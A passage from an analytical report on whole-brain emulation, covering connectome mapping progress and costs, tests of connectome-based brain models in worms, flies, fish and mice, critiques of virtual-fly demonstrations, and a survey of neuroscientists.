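| 2024 | Human, 1 cubic millimetre of cortex | 16,000 identified cells | 104 neurons |
| 2025 | Mouse, 1 cubic millimetre of visual cortex | 120,000 neurons, 523 million synapses | A small fraction |
| 2025 | Male fly, brain and nerve cord | 166,000 neurons | Complete |

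In a September 2026 article for Google, *See a map of the male fruit fly brain*, Januszewski and Jain (2026) presented a map of the male fly's nervous system. Google produced the map with the research centre HHMI Janelia and other partners. It appears to be the same map that Zanichelli and colleagues had listed a year earlier, so the 2026 article probably does not reflect a further increase in size.

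The largest completely mapped nervous system grew from 300 neurons in 1986 to 166,000 in 2025, an average doubling time of 4.3 years. The growth was uneven: the record stayed at roughly the size of the worm's nervous system for more than three decades, then rose several hundredfold within a few years. Extrapolating the average rate gives a complete mouse map in about 2062, but an average over such a jump is a poor guide to when the next one will come.

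Researchers can also image much more tissue than they can proofread. The mouse sample has about 19 times the volume of the male fly's whole nervous system. It is especially useful to modellers because its data include both activity and wiring. The team recorded the mouse's neurons while showing it short video clips, then mapped them (Princeton University, 2025).

The next mapping target is ten cubic millimetres, or 2–3% of a mouse brain. Global Neurology Academy's *Human Brain Seems Impossible to Map. What If We Started With Mice?* reports $33 million in funding for a group that will start with a region this size in and around the hippocampus, which is important for memory. Google Research, a partner, compares the effort to the early Human Genome Project, when scientists sequenced a small part of the genome while improving their methods. Scaling the grant by volume gives about $1.5 billion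 for a whole mouse brain, but the grant is a budget for developing methods, not the price of a finished map.

The amount of data is also a problem. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, a cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ voxels (three-dimensional pixels), so a mouse brain of 440 cubic millimetres contains 4.4 × 10¹⁷. Storing them takes 0.44 exabytes (440,000 terabytes) at one byte per voxel, or 0.88 exabytes at two. The difference probably explains why Zanichelli and colleagues give about half an exabyte on their website and one exabyte in their full report. They also mention methods that compress such data up to 128-fold.

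### The price of a mouse connectome

The worm connectome of 1986 cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and recent zebrafish projects cost about $100. The long-run rate of decline follows from those two figures:

16,500 ÷ 100 = 165, which is about 7.4 halvings

39 years ÷ 7.4 ≈ 5.3 years per halving

Some recent estimates for the mouse are far below this trend. *Scaling up connectomics*, published in 2023 by the British research foundation Wellcome, recommends mapping a whole mouse brain with electron microscopes as a goal for the following 10 to 15 years. It warns that proofreading might take about 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time. Schons gives the costs as $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading. Imaging would take 20 microscopes about five years, and the whole project would take up to 17 years.

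E11 Bio (2024), a nonprofit that develops mapping technology, adapted Wellcome's estimate and included $800 million for aligning the images and tracing neurons by computer. E11 Bio says proofreading accounts for more than 95% of the total cost. That is true at the top of the estimate's range, but at the bottom proofreading accounts for about 86%.

In January 2026 Schons wrote that recent advances could make it possible to map the whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. The table compares the estimates, assuming 70 million neurons in a mouse brain for each.

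| Item | Total | Per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Proofreading, Wellcome estimate | $7–21 billion | $100–300 |
| Alignment and tracing, E11 Bio's adaptation | $800 million | $11 |
| Imaging, Wellcome estimate | $200–300 million | $3–4 |
| Whole map, Schons | $100 million | $1.40 |

A fall from $100 to $1.40 per neuron is about 70-fold, or 6.1 halvings. At the trend rate of one halving every 5.3 years, it would take about 32 years, until the late 2050s. For it to happen in five years, costs would have to halve every ten months. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* projects a slightly steeper fall, to about $1 per neuron by 2030. To reach either figure on time, costs would have to suddenly start falling much faster than they have so far.

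The $100 million estimate is also the developer's own projection. According to Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains*, E11 Bio expects to deliver a mouse connectome for that price in five years, counted from when its tools are complete. Later in his essay, Schons gives a more cautious figure. Assuming that proofreading becomes almost fully automatic, he expects the first mouse connectome to cost "the low hundreds of millions" and later ones tens of millions each. The first would cost more mostly because of the microscopes that must be bought.

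The starting price is uncertain as well. Wellcome's 100,000 person-years come to about three hours per neuron. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* reports a similar rate for the human cortex sample, where experts spent over 3.5 hours correcting each neuron. But Schons writes that a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more, and he puts the cost of proofreading in rodents at about $1,000 per neuron. At that price, proofreading a whole mouse brain would cost $70 billion. Part of the gap may come from which neurons people choose to proofread, since most neurons in the cerebellum are tiny, while cortical neurons can have very long branches. If $1,000 is the right starting point, the price per neuron would take 50 years to fall to $1.40 on the long-run trend.

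Schons multiplies his mouse figures by a thousand to estimate that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion. Yet he forecasts that a complete human emulation in the late 2040s, including its connectome, would cost only tens of billions. His forecast therefore depends on mapping becoming much cheaper than it would be at the equipment prices in his connectome estimate.

### Three techniques that could break the trend

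Schons attributes the lower mouse estimate to expansion microscopy, protein barcodes and automated proofreading. Cheaper proofreading alone could not lower the estimate that far, because even if proofreading were free, the imaging, alignment and tracing in the table would still cost about a billion dollars.

**Expansion microscopy** makes imaging cheaper by swelling the tissue until an ordinary light microscope can capture its fine detail. These microscopes can't distinguish points less than about 200 nanometres apart, while synapses and the thinnest branches of neurons require a resolution of 10 or 20 nanometres. After a 20-fold expansion, points that were 10 nanometres apart are 200 nanometres apart, and a light microscope can separate them. Researchers can also stain particular proteins, such as receptors, which electron microscopes barely reveal.

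Expanding a mouse brain 20-fold in each direction makes it 8,000 times larger in volume, or about 3.5 litres. *A First Step for Expansion X-Ray Microscopy* (2026) describes the resulting imaging time as a serious limit and explores X-rays as a faster alternative. The experiment produced what its author believes are the first X-ray images of expanded tissue, but they showed only cell bodies and none of the branches that researchers must trace to build a connectome.

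Very fast light microscopes may solve the problem without X-rays. *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (2026) gives rough figures, partly gathered from scientists in the field, for how many voxels each method can image per dollar. Current multi-beam electron microscopes image about 10⁹, and the fastest light microscope for expanded tissue images about 10¹¹. At those rates, imaging the 4.4 × 10¹⁷ voxels of a mouse brain would cost roughly $440 million with electron microscopes or $4.4 million with the light microscope.

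These figures are accurate only to within about a factor of ten. For the electron microscope, the throughput and hourly cost in the same table imply a total cost of about $2.5 billion. Light microscopy's hundredfold advantage would remain despite errors of that size, but nobody has yet achieved it at the necessary resolution. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers have reached a resolution of about 20 nanometres in mouse cortex, enough to trace every neuron in a sample. They have also imaged whole mouse brains far faster than electron microscopes could, but at lower resolution.

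**Protein barcodes** make neurons easier to tell apart. Researchers alter neurons so that each produces its own random combination of marker proteins, and then stain the proteins in different colours. When tracing software loses a thin branch, it can look for a nearby fragment with the same combination. The number of possible barcodes grows quickly with the number of markers. In fruit flies, a system called Bitbow uses five fluorescent proteins in three parts of the cell, which gives 15 markers that can each be on or off:

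2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 barcodes

The subtraction removes the case in which every marker is off. In a mouse, about 2,000 neurons would share each barcode, but they could be confused only where two of them run close together.

Zanichelli and colleagues describe their use of barcodes to match fragments across gaps as a proof of concept. Scaling it up means getting the barcode markers into almost every neuron of a living animal and staining them throughout the brain. If the staining takes several rounds, each imaged separately, the cost of imaging rises in proportion to the number of rounds. Larval zebrafish are difficult to barcode because they develop so quickly. Humans would be harder still, because barcoding would mean altering neurons throughout a living person's brain. Savings from barcodes in mice may therefore not carry over to a human connectome.

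**Automated proofreading** is aimed at the largest cost, human proofreading. PATHFINDER, a tool that Google Research released in May 2025, uses a neural network trained on thousands of neurons that people had already checked. For each possible join between two fragments, the network scores how closely the result matches a real neuron in branching, curvature and proportions. Schons writes that PATHFINDER cuts human proofreading about 80-fold.

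An 80-fold cut would reduce Wellcome's estimate of $7–21 billion to $90–260 million. Even the lower figure would use almost all of the $100 million budget. Schons puts PATHFINDER's speed at 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. If this means an hour of human work, a mouse brain would take about 6.5 million hours, or over 3,000 person-years, which would cost even more.

Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that the latest software has cut the cost of proofreading to about that of imaging, which makes it affordable to reconstruct cubic-millimetre samples completely. A mouse brain is about 440 times as large as such a sample.

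The cautious estimate, in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, is thus much better supported than the $100 million one. It requires imaging and tracing to become several times cheaper, and automated proofreading to work about as well on a whole brain as on small samples. The $100 million estimate requires better proofreading than PATHFINDER has shown and a combination of imaging speed and resolution that nobody has achieved.

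### Few points and different species

The 5.3-year halving time is only weak evidence against either estimate because it rests on so few data points. Zanichelli and colleagues' cost chart uses best estimates for three major projects, in worms, flies and zebrafish, along with expert estimates of current costs. The chart starts with the worm map, which a small team spent 15 years making, largely by tracing neurons with coloured pens on printed images. It ends with a zebrafish map that was still being proofread when Schons wrote his essay. He reports that the zebrafish project had already cost more than $10 million, or over $100 for each of the fish's 100,000 neurons.

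The trend also depends on whether cost is measured per neuron or per unit of volume. Mouse neurons have longer branches than the neurons of smaller animals, so there is more tissue to image and trace for each one. Brain volume per neuron is about 300 cubic micrometres in the fly, 800 in the larval zebrafish and 6,300 in the mouse. The table repeats the halving-time calculation with cost per cubic millimetre.

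| | Per neuron | Per cubic millimetre |
|---|---|---|
| Worm, 1986 | $16,500 | $2.5 billion |
| Zebrafish, 2025 | $100 | $125 million |
| Halving time | 5.3 years | 9 years |
| Mouse at $100 million | $1.40 | $230,000 |
| Years to reach it on trend | 32 | 82 |

The worm's volume includes its whole body, most of which isn't nervous tissue, so the right-hand column understates how far costs have fallen. Even so, the same projects can yield very different dates depending on the unit used, and neither unit is obviously correct. Imaging costs depend mainly on volume, while proofreading costs depend on the number of neurons and the length of their branches. The volumes are also uncertain. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) puts the fly brain at less than half the size that Zanichelli and colleagues give, which makes a mouse brain about 29,000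 times larger than a fly's instead of about 11,000.

A comparison within one species avoids some of these problems. In 2018, researchers needed an average of 11.2 hours to reconstruct each of 120 neurons in the first complete set of images of an adult fly brain. The 2020 map of half the central brain took 50 to 100 person-years, or roughly 5 to 9 hours per neuron. UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain* reports that the consortium behind the 2024 whole-brain map needed an estimated 33 person-years, or just under half an hour per neuron. The time per neuron therefore fell 24-fold in six years, halving about every 1.3 years, roughly four times as fast as the long-run cost trend.

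The fly therefore shows that a break of this kind can happen when software takes over work from people. Proofreading a mouse brain for $100 million would require costs to fall 70- to 210-fold from Wellcome's estimate. That would take 8 to 10 years at the fly's pace, compared with 32 to 41 years at the long-run rate. This is encouraging for the mouse, but the fly projects did not all aim for the same completeness, and mouse neurons are much larger. When Zanichelli and colleagues published their survey in 2025, nobody had fully proofread even one cubic millimetre of mammalian brain. Once someone does, forecasters will be able to estimate the price of a mouse connectome better from the cost of that work than from the trend line from worm to fish.

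## Working models of worm, fish, fly and mouse brains

A cheaper connectome brings emulation closer only if a model built from it behaves like the animal. Researchers have built models at every scale from the worm to the human brain, but have given most of them only easy tests. In the most informative tests, researchers switch the same neuron on or off in the model and in a living animal, then compare the effects.

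### The worm: stimulating one neuron at a time

The worm's connectome lets researchers check how far wiring predicts activity. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues used light to stimulate neurons in the worm's head one at a time while recording calcium activity in the others. In each of 113 awake, immobilized worms, they stimulated a neuron every 30 seconds for up to 40 minutes. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all the pairs in the head. In 1,310 of those pairs, or 6%, stimulating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other, either directly or through neurons in between.

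They then repeated the experiment in a simulation based on the connectome. They took the strength of each connection from its synapse count, estimated from gene expression whether it was excitatory or inhibitory, and made common assumptions about timing. Pairs with a large predicted response did tend to have a larger real one. But the predicted sizes were so far off that the simulation scored below zero on R², a standard measure of fit:

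R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors ÷ sum of squared differences from the average)

A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than guessing the average response for every pair.

Randi and colleagues adjusted the strengths and signs of the connections to fit their measurements as closely as possible, without adding new connections. The agreement improved but remained poor, so wrong connection strengths were only part of the problem. Neurons also signal without synapses, by releasing neuropeptides, small molecules that drift through the surrounding fluid to other cells. A connectome doesn't show where these molecules go. In 18 mutant worms that cannot release them normally, activity matched the wiring somewhat better.

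The team found 53 pairs, only 4% of the connected pairs, whose connection seemed to depend entirely on this kind of signalling. Randi and colleagues consider 53 a lower bound, but the match was still poor in the mutants, so neuropeptides probably do not explain most of the disagreement. Learning, changes in the worm's internal state, differences between individuals and errors in the simulation's assumptions could all contribute. The genetic changes that made the experiment possible also slowed the worms to at most a fifth of their normal speed.

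Randi and colleagues predicted which neurons would be active together in unstimulated worms more accurately from the measured responses than from the connectome. For the worm, a wiring diagram with estimated strengths is therefore a poor substitute for perturbation experiments.

Recent worm models still fill many of the gaps by fitting. In 2024, researchers at Peking University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published an embodied model with 136 detailed neurons. They adjusted its connections until pairs of neurons were active together about as often as in recordings, then linked it to a simulated body, which zigzagged towards food. The behaviour is wormlike, but many different sets of connection strengths could produce it. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* reports a more direct comparison, in which researchers stimulated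 the simulated neurons that control forward and backward crawling one at a time and checked the responses against those in the atlas.

In 2023, Gal Haspel and colleagues proposed extending such experiments to the worm's entire nervous system. They argue that learning how a neuron's output depends on its inputs requires perturbing those inputs, singly and in combination, while observing all the outputs. They consider this feasible in the worm because its neurons are transparent and have the same identities in every animal, which lets researchers pool results from many experiments.

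The number of worms needed rises quickly with the number of neurons stimulated together. At one stimulation every 30 seconds, a 40-minute session allows 80 stimulations. The 188 neurons in the head form 17,578 pairs, so stimulating every pair once would take about 220 worms. Stimulating every group of three once would take about 13,600. Each combination would also need repeats because responses vary from trial to trial. A few well-equipped laboratories could test all the pairs, but a systematic study of larger groups would need automation or a good way to choose which ones to test.

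### The fly: from wiring to predictions about feeding

Connectome models have done better in the fly, at least on narrower questions. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled nearly the whole adult brain and tested the results in living flies. They proceeded as follows:

1. They took 127,400 neurons and their connections from FlyWire, the female fly connectome completed in 2024.
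2. They used software predictions of each neuron's neurotransmitter, the chemical it releases at synapses, to decide whether it excites or inhibits its targets.
3. They set the strength of each connection to its number of synapses multiplied by 0.275 millivolts (mV).
4. They gave every neuron the same simple rules for adding up its inputs and firing.
5. They made chosen sensory neurons fire at a fixed rate and recorded which other neurons fired in response.

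The rules describe a "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron, which accumulates input but gradually loses it again. If v is the neuron's voltage and g the input it is currently receiving, then:

20 ms × dv/dt = (−52 mV − v) + g

5 ms × dg/dt = −g

Without input, the voltage settles at −52 mV. If it rises above −45 mV, the neuron fires and its voltage resets. After 1.8 milliseconds, g in each target neuron rises or falls by 0.275 mV for every synapse between the two neurons.

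A resting neuron therefore has to gain 7 mV to fire. Because g fades quickly and the voltage v responds slowly, a sudden input raises v by only about 16% of the input's size. A single burst must reach about 44 mV to make a resting neuron fire, which takes about 160 synapses acting at once. A typical connection has only a few synapses, so most neurons fire only when many inputs arrive close together.

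The researchers took the neurons' properties from earlier studies, leaving the 0.275 mV per synapse as the only free parameter. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, who later reused the model, report in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) that the researchers chose this value so that sugar would activate MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. MN9's response to sugar is therefore not an independent success, but it does depend on the real connection strengths. With the sugar neurons firing 100 times a second, MN9 fired in every simulation that used the measured strengths, but in only 1 of 100 that used randomly shuffled ones.

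Shiu and colleagues compared the model with earlier experiments and with new ones, in which they used light to activate or silence particular types of neuron.

| Prediction about feeding | Number tested | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Known feeding neurons respond to sugar | 10 | 10 |
| Activating those neurons triggers MN9 | 10 | 8 |
| Known essential neurons reduce MN9's response to sugar by over 20% when silenced | 5 | 3 |
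| Activating a neuron type does or doesn't extend the proboscis | 106 | 101 |
| Silencing a neuron type reduces the response to water | 6 | 5 |
| Silencing a neuron type leaves the response to water unchanged | 5 | 4 |

Of the 164 testable predictions, 91% were correct. The activation screen in the fourth row inflates that figure, because only 14 of its 106 neuron types made real flies extend the proboscis. Predicting "no" every time would have been right for 92 of them, or 87%. The model got 95% right and, more impressively, found 10 of the 14 active types with only one false alarm. Without the screen, Shiu and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 84%.

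A surprising prediction that proves correct is better evidence for a model than an expected one. Earlier work had linked taste neurons called Ir94e with attraction to low salt, but in the model they suppressed feeding. Activating them in live flies had the same effect. The model also correctly predicted that bitter-sensing neurons would suppress the response to strong sugar and that Ir94e neurons would not.

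In the circuit that makes a fly groom its antennae, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to the same grooming neuron, with 103 synapses from one group and 78 from the other. From synapse counts alone, one would expect both groups to excite it. In the researchers' model only the first group did, and recordings from living flies confirmed this. A possible explanation from the model is that the second group activates other neurons that inhibit the grooming neuron, but the researchers had not yet tested this in flies.

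Most of the errors have recognizable causes. Neurons in the model are silent until stimulated, so activating an inhibitory neuron on its own has no effect because it has nothing to suppress. In a real brain, suppressing one inhibitory neuron can release another neuron to fire. This is probably why the model failed on a cell type called Phantom. It also failed on a cell type called Usnea, which seems to rely on neuropeptides.

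The fly results are compatible with the poor match in the worm, because the tests were different. Shiu and colleagues mostly tested whether a neuron would respond at all, in two well-studied circuits that run from the senses to movement. They did not expect the firing rates to be accurate. The worm study compared the size of the response across most pairs of neurons in the head, and the wiring there also helped somewhat to distinguish large responses from small ones. The fly model's 91% success rate was on selected yes-or-no questions, so it does not mean that the model predicts 91% of the fly brain's activity correctly.

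Another group, led by Janne Lappalainen, fixed the connections in a model of the fly's visual system to match the connectome, then trained the remaining unknown parameters until the network could detect motion. According to Troitsky Variant, a Russian science newspaper, the model's activity agreed with the results of about 25 independent studies that the researchers had not used for fitting. Training can therefore add to what a connectome shows, provided that researchers check the model on data it was not trained to match.

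### Fish: forecasting the next half-minute

The larval zebrafish is the best vertebrate for such checks, because researchers can record most of its brain at once. In 2025, Google Research, HHMI Janelia and their partners released ZAPBench, a benchmark based on calcium recordings of more than 70,000 neurons in one fish. The fish saw a series of visual scenes while a microscope recorded its brain about once a second. Each model receives a short stretch of the recording and forecasts every neuron's activity over roughly the next 30 seconds. Its score is its average error on parts of the recording not used to train it.

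The first models did better than simple baselines, such as assuming that each neuron would stay at its average level, but their predictions could still be improved considerably. They were general forecasting programs that used no data on how the fish's neurons are connected, so even with an excellent score they would be good simulations, not emulations.

It should become more useful for judging emulation once the connectome of the same fish is complete. Researchers could then give one forecasting model the real wiring and another a scrambled version. If the model with the real wiring did no better, they would have reason to doubt that it was using the wiring correctly.

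### Mouse and human models: size without detail

At larger scales, the most prominent results concern computing power. In 2025 a team from the Allen Institute and several Japanese institutions used the Fugaku supercomputer to simulate a mouse cortex with about nine million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Each neuron had a branching shape and realistic electrical properties. The team had no connectome to copy, so it generated the individual connections from data about cell types and the pathways between regions. The simulation showed that a supercomputer could run a model of this size and detail, but it did not show that the model worked like any particular mouse's cortex.

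A team led by researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai built the human simulation mentioned earlier, which had 86 billion simplified neurons. It had up to 47.8 trillion synapses, about 5% of the number that Sandberg and Bostrom assumed for a human brain. The team based the large-scale connections on brain scans and adjusted the model to reproduce the changes in blood oxygen that a scanner records. The model closely matched the signals recorded from a person at rest.

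Such a scan is weak evidence about the neurons, because each point in it averages over hundreds of thousands of them, and many different patterns of firing would give the same average. Adding neurons to a model makes this problem worse unless measurements increase too, because each one adds unknown parameters.

A smaller mouse model has passed a more demanding test. Researchers on the project that mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex trained an artificial neural network on neural recordings from mice watching videos. The network then predicted how neurons would respond to types of image that were not in its training data. This is better evidence of a model's accuracy than its number of neurons. But like the fish forecasts, the test concerns the model's outputs, and the network's internal connections were learned from the recordings rather than copied from the mouse.

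### What Eon Systems built

In a March 2026 video, Eon Systems presented a virtual fly as the first upload capable of several behaviours. Imaginary dust prompted it to groom, and food prompted it to eat. The company's technical post *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), published days later, describes the project as an integration of existing models. The brain is Shiu and colleagues' model, and the body is NeuroMechFly, an open-source model with 87 joints. The two exchange information every 15 milliseconds, so the fly's movements change what it senses.

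The table separates the contributions to the fly's behaviour, going by the company's own description.

| Part of the demonstration | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Spread of activity through the brain | Connectome, with Shiu and colleagues' simple neurons |
| Activity in the visual system | Lappalainen and colleagues' trained model, with little influence on behaviour |
| Which sensory neurons fire on contact with food or dust, and how fast | Known biology, with rates set by hand |
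| Choice of brain outputs that control turning, speed, grooming and feeding | Earlier experiments on those neurons |
| How strongly each output affects the body | Set by hand |
| Leg movements during walking | Controllers trained to imitate real flies |

The connectome therefore mainly passed signals from a few sensory neurons to a few output neurons. Eon Systems compares these outputs to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, because someone who knows their positions can predict much of what the car will do without simulating the engine. In a real fly, more than a thousand neurons carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord, which has its own circuits for coordinating the legs. Eon used only a handful of these neurons and replaced the nerve cord with controllers.

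Feeding and grooming are the best-supported parts of the demonstration, because Shiu and colleagues had already tested both circuits in living flies. The walking is much weaker evidence, because lifelike movement can come from training alone. The virtual fly in HHMI Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* walks and flies realistically under the control of an artificial neural network trained on the movements of real flies.

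The accuracy figures attached to the demonstration also came from elsewhere, and they don't measure how well the embodied fly reproduces a real fly's behaviour. The 91% that Eon's chief executive cited is the share of correct predictions in Shiu and colleagues' study, whose model had no body. The company's announcements also mentioned 95%, a figure that Troitsky Variant could not find in the original paper. It may refer to the activation screen, where 101 of 106 predictions (95%) were correct.

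Outsiders could not easily run that test. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported in March that Eon had published the code for the brain model, most of which was already public, but not the code that connects the model to the body. According to Troitsky Variant, the combined system still had no peer-reviewed paper in October 2026.

Eon Systems has since made more modest claims. In its technical post, it acknowledged that the fly lacks learning, hormones and most internal states such as hunger. It also warned against taking the result as proof that structure alone can reproduce everything a fly does. Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, told the neuroscience news site The Transmitter that the fly was "not a full blown copy". In the site's article *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, he suggests calling it a digital twin or an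 embodied model instead.

### The digital sphinx

That article's main subject is an experiment by Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and her colleagues. About two weeks after Eon's announcement, they posted a preprint, *The digital sphinx* (2026), in which a worm's connectome controls a fly's body. They turned the worm's 302 neurons into a network with fixed connections and fed it sensory signals from the fly's body. They placed a second, artificial network between the worm's motor neurons and the fly's legs, and trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the legs moved like those of a real fly.

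The combination learned to walk realistically because the trained network had learned to turn whatever activity it received into leg movements. The result cannot mean that the worm's connectome contains instructions for walking, since a worm has no legs and has fewer neurons than a fly has leg motor neurons. Brunton and colleagues argue that a random network could have replaced the worm's connectome.

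But they had not tested that claim, and the referees asked them to do so in reviews that the journal eLife published with the preprint. One referee suggested replacing the connectome with a random or shuffled network to see whether the fly still walked. Two others pointed out that worms crawl by bending rhythmically, so the trained network may have used a real rhythm in the worm's nervous system. If so, the method might fail at less repetitive behaviour, such as navigating by sight.

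Eon's fly only partly resembles the sphinx. The Transmitter reports that Eon also used deep reinforcement learning to join the parts together, while Eon Systems describes walking controllers trained by imitation and connections between brain and body set by hand. On either account, training produced the leg movements, so the sphinx result suggests that they reveal little about the fly's connectome. But that result doesn't show that a worm's connectome could have controlled when the fly groomed and when it ate. To find out whether the fly's real wiring controlled this, Eon would have to scramble the connections in its brain model, keep everything else the same, and see which behaviours survived.

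Demonstrations of this kind multiplied after the release of the male fly connectome. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined several that had spread on social media, including flies that seemed to play video games. He found that most of those he could trace to a source did not demonstrate a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly's creator, for example, acknowledged that it could play only the one track it had learned, and it made little use of what it saw. In other projects, a flexible trained program sat on top of the connectome, or training changed the strengths of the connectome's connections. Mineault thinks getting a complete loop to work with an intact connectome is still a research problem.

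Formal studies use similar training methods, though often for a different purpose. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026), a network with the fly's wiring learns to walk by imitating another program, then improves through reinforcement learning. *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026) departs further from biology. Its network keeps the pattern of connections but learns a new strength for each, and one of its tasks is adding numbers such as 38 and 45. The results may be useful for designing artificial networks, but they provide little evidence about what the original fly could do.

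### Real wiring against rewired controls

Minnick and colleagues ran the control that the demonstrations lacked by comparing their model with a rewired version, in which each neuron kept the same number of connections and the same balance of excitation and inhibition but had different partners. Their model has 172,433 neurons from the brain and nerve cord of a female fly, and it simulates them the way Shiu and colleagues did, with the same parameters.

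They first tested 15 pathways with known functions, without a body, and wrote down the criteria in advance. To pass, a pathway had to carry the signal, produce the right effect and stop working in the rewired version. Seven passed, four failed, and the other four either worked only under special conditions or had an effect that was reversed or unreadable. Pathways that provided at least about 2% of the target neuron's input generally carried a signal, while those that provided a few hundredths of a percent did not.

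A connectome can miss connections that a working model needs. When a fly flees, a neuron called the giant fibre triggers the muscles for take-off, partly through a direct electrical link that the connectome does not record. The model's giant fibre couldn't activate its target until the researchers added a connection by hand.

Then they linked the network to the NeuroMechFly body with two fixed, untrained rules. One converts smells and approaching objects into the firing of sensory neurons, and the other converts the firing of certain output neurons into steps and turns. Twenty simulated flies searched nine arenas for a total of 32 odour sources.

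| Controller | Average share of odour sources reached |
|---|---|
| Real wiring | 95% |
| Rewired | 18% |
| Real wiring without the mushroom body | 11% |
| Random walk | 7% |

The mushroom body is the part of the fly's brain that learns which smells to approach or avoid. When the researchers recorded the fly's leg commands and replayed them from a slightly different starting direction without sensory feedback, the fly reached only 2% of the sources.

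The gap between 95% and 18% is weaker evidence than it looks that the wiring produces navigation. One of the fixed rules compares the smell on the fly's left and right to calculate which way to turn. The network contributes the "valence", a number that determines whether the fly turns towards the smell or away from it, and how sharply. In an arena with three smell sources, flies without a mushroom body reached none. When the researchers fixed the valence at a positive value, the same flies reached all three, and rewired flies reached 2.55 on average.

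So the wiring did matter, but for this task it mainly had to supply a positive number. Minnick and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that the connectome calculates the turn. The result is more limited than their headline figure suggests, but it is still far more informative than a video because the controls show which part produced the turn.

The network also represented smells unrealistically. In a living fly, an odour activates 5–10% of the mushroom body's main neurons, called Kenyon cells. In the model, every odour activated about 68% of them, and most stayed active after the odour had gone. The researchers had to reduce one class of connection to 15% of its original strength to get a realistic level of activity.

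That adjustment determined whether the fly could learn. The researchers added a rule that weakened certain connections whenever a punishment signal arrived. After training that paired an odour with punishment, none of 20 flies approached the odour, though all had done so before. But in the unadjusted network, punishment alone had the same effect, so the flies had not learned to associate the two. In the adjusted network, all 20 flies still approached the odour after punishment alone, and none did after the two were paired. A lifelike change in behaviour can therefore occur for the wrong reason, so tests of learning need a comparison such as punishment alone.

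### Tests that would count as progress

Better models should first predict neural activity that was not used to build them. A fair test needs simple baselines, such as assuming that activity will not change, and should include situations unlike those in the training data. A model meant for emulation should also predict activity better than the same model with scrambled wiring. The fish whose brain is now being mapped could provide this test for a vertebrate.

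Predicting responses to perturbation is harder, because correlations alone are not enough. Researchers could build a worm model from most of the atlas, hold back the responses to stimulating some of the neurons, and test how well the model predicts them. Since the existing connectome simulation had an R² below zero, even a modest positive score on the held-out neurons would be an advance. Good predictions for combinations of neurons would be a much bigger advance. A larger and less selective version of Shiu and colleagues' activation screen would provide a similar test for the fly, as long as it scored the strength of each response as well as its presence.

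Reproducing what an individual animal has learned is the hardest test, and no one has tried it with any of these models. Minnick and colleagues taught their model fly something new, but they didn't recover anything the original fly had learned, as Kaufman's test with trained worms would require.

Success in the fly may also carry over poorly to mammals. Mineault points out that fly brains are wired much alike and that this wiring determines much of what flies do, while learning matters more in the mammalian cortex. A model of a typical fly can therefore get many things right without information about an individual's past, but a model of a typical mouse would probably miss more.

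Even in the fly, the maps may not yet be accurate enough to distinguish individuals. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) compares maps of the circuit that tracks which way a fly is facing, and finds that reconstruction introduces differences about as large as those between flies. These differences can break trained models of the circuit. Minnick and colleagues ran into a similar problem with their connectome, which shows about 37 outgoing synapses for each Kenyon cell, compared with about 200 in an earlier map of another fly. They attribute the gap to the software that detects synapses. If a model built from such a map failed to behave like its own fly, researchers could not tell whether the error was in the model or the map.

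## Expert surveys, forecasting platforms and the record of past predictions

Recordings, maps and models show what researchers can do now, but a forecaster still has to judge how fast the remaining progress will be. Some researchers have surveyed specialists about this, and forecasting platforms collect the views of volunteers. The median dates for a human emulation from these two kinds of source are about 50 years apart. Past predictions offer some check on such judgements, although few of the predicted dates have passed.

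### The 2025 survey of neuroscientists

In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) asked 312 neuroscientists how brains store long-term memories and when emulations might exist. They ran the survey between August and October 2024 and recruited two groups by email. The "engram experts" had published on engrams, the physical traces that memories leave in the brain. The others had abstracts in the programme of COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience.

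| Group | Working addresses | Responses | Response rate | Answered every mandatory question | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engram experts | 273 | 33 | 12.1% | 25 | $75 |
| COSYNE | 3,830 | 279 | 7.3% | 205 | $20 |

Almost nine in ten respondents came from COSYNE, so the overall results mostly reflect computational and systems neuroscientists. The low response rates leave room for bias, but the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so enthusiasts for emulation had no special reason to reply. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, who ran the survey, have a stake in the subject. They disclose in the preprint that the research association CryoDAO funded the work and that two of the three authors work for organisations that preserve people's brains or bodies after death. They have published the questions and the responses, so others can check the results.

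Several questions concerned brain preservation, because a preserved brain keeps its structure but has no activity. The researchers told respondents to assume that a brain had been chemically fixed and then cooled for storage, and that the method had worked perfectly. The median respondent gave a 41% chance that such a brain would retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. For an emulation that reproduces the original animal's long-term memory behaviour, the median was 40% given the brain's structure and recordings from other members of the species, and 62% given recordings from the same animal as well.

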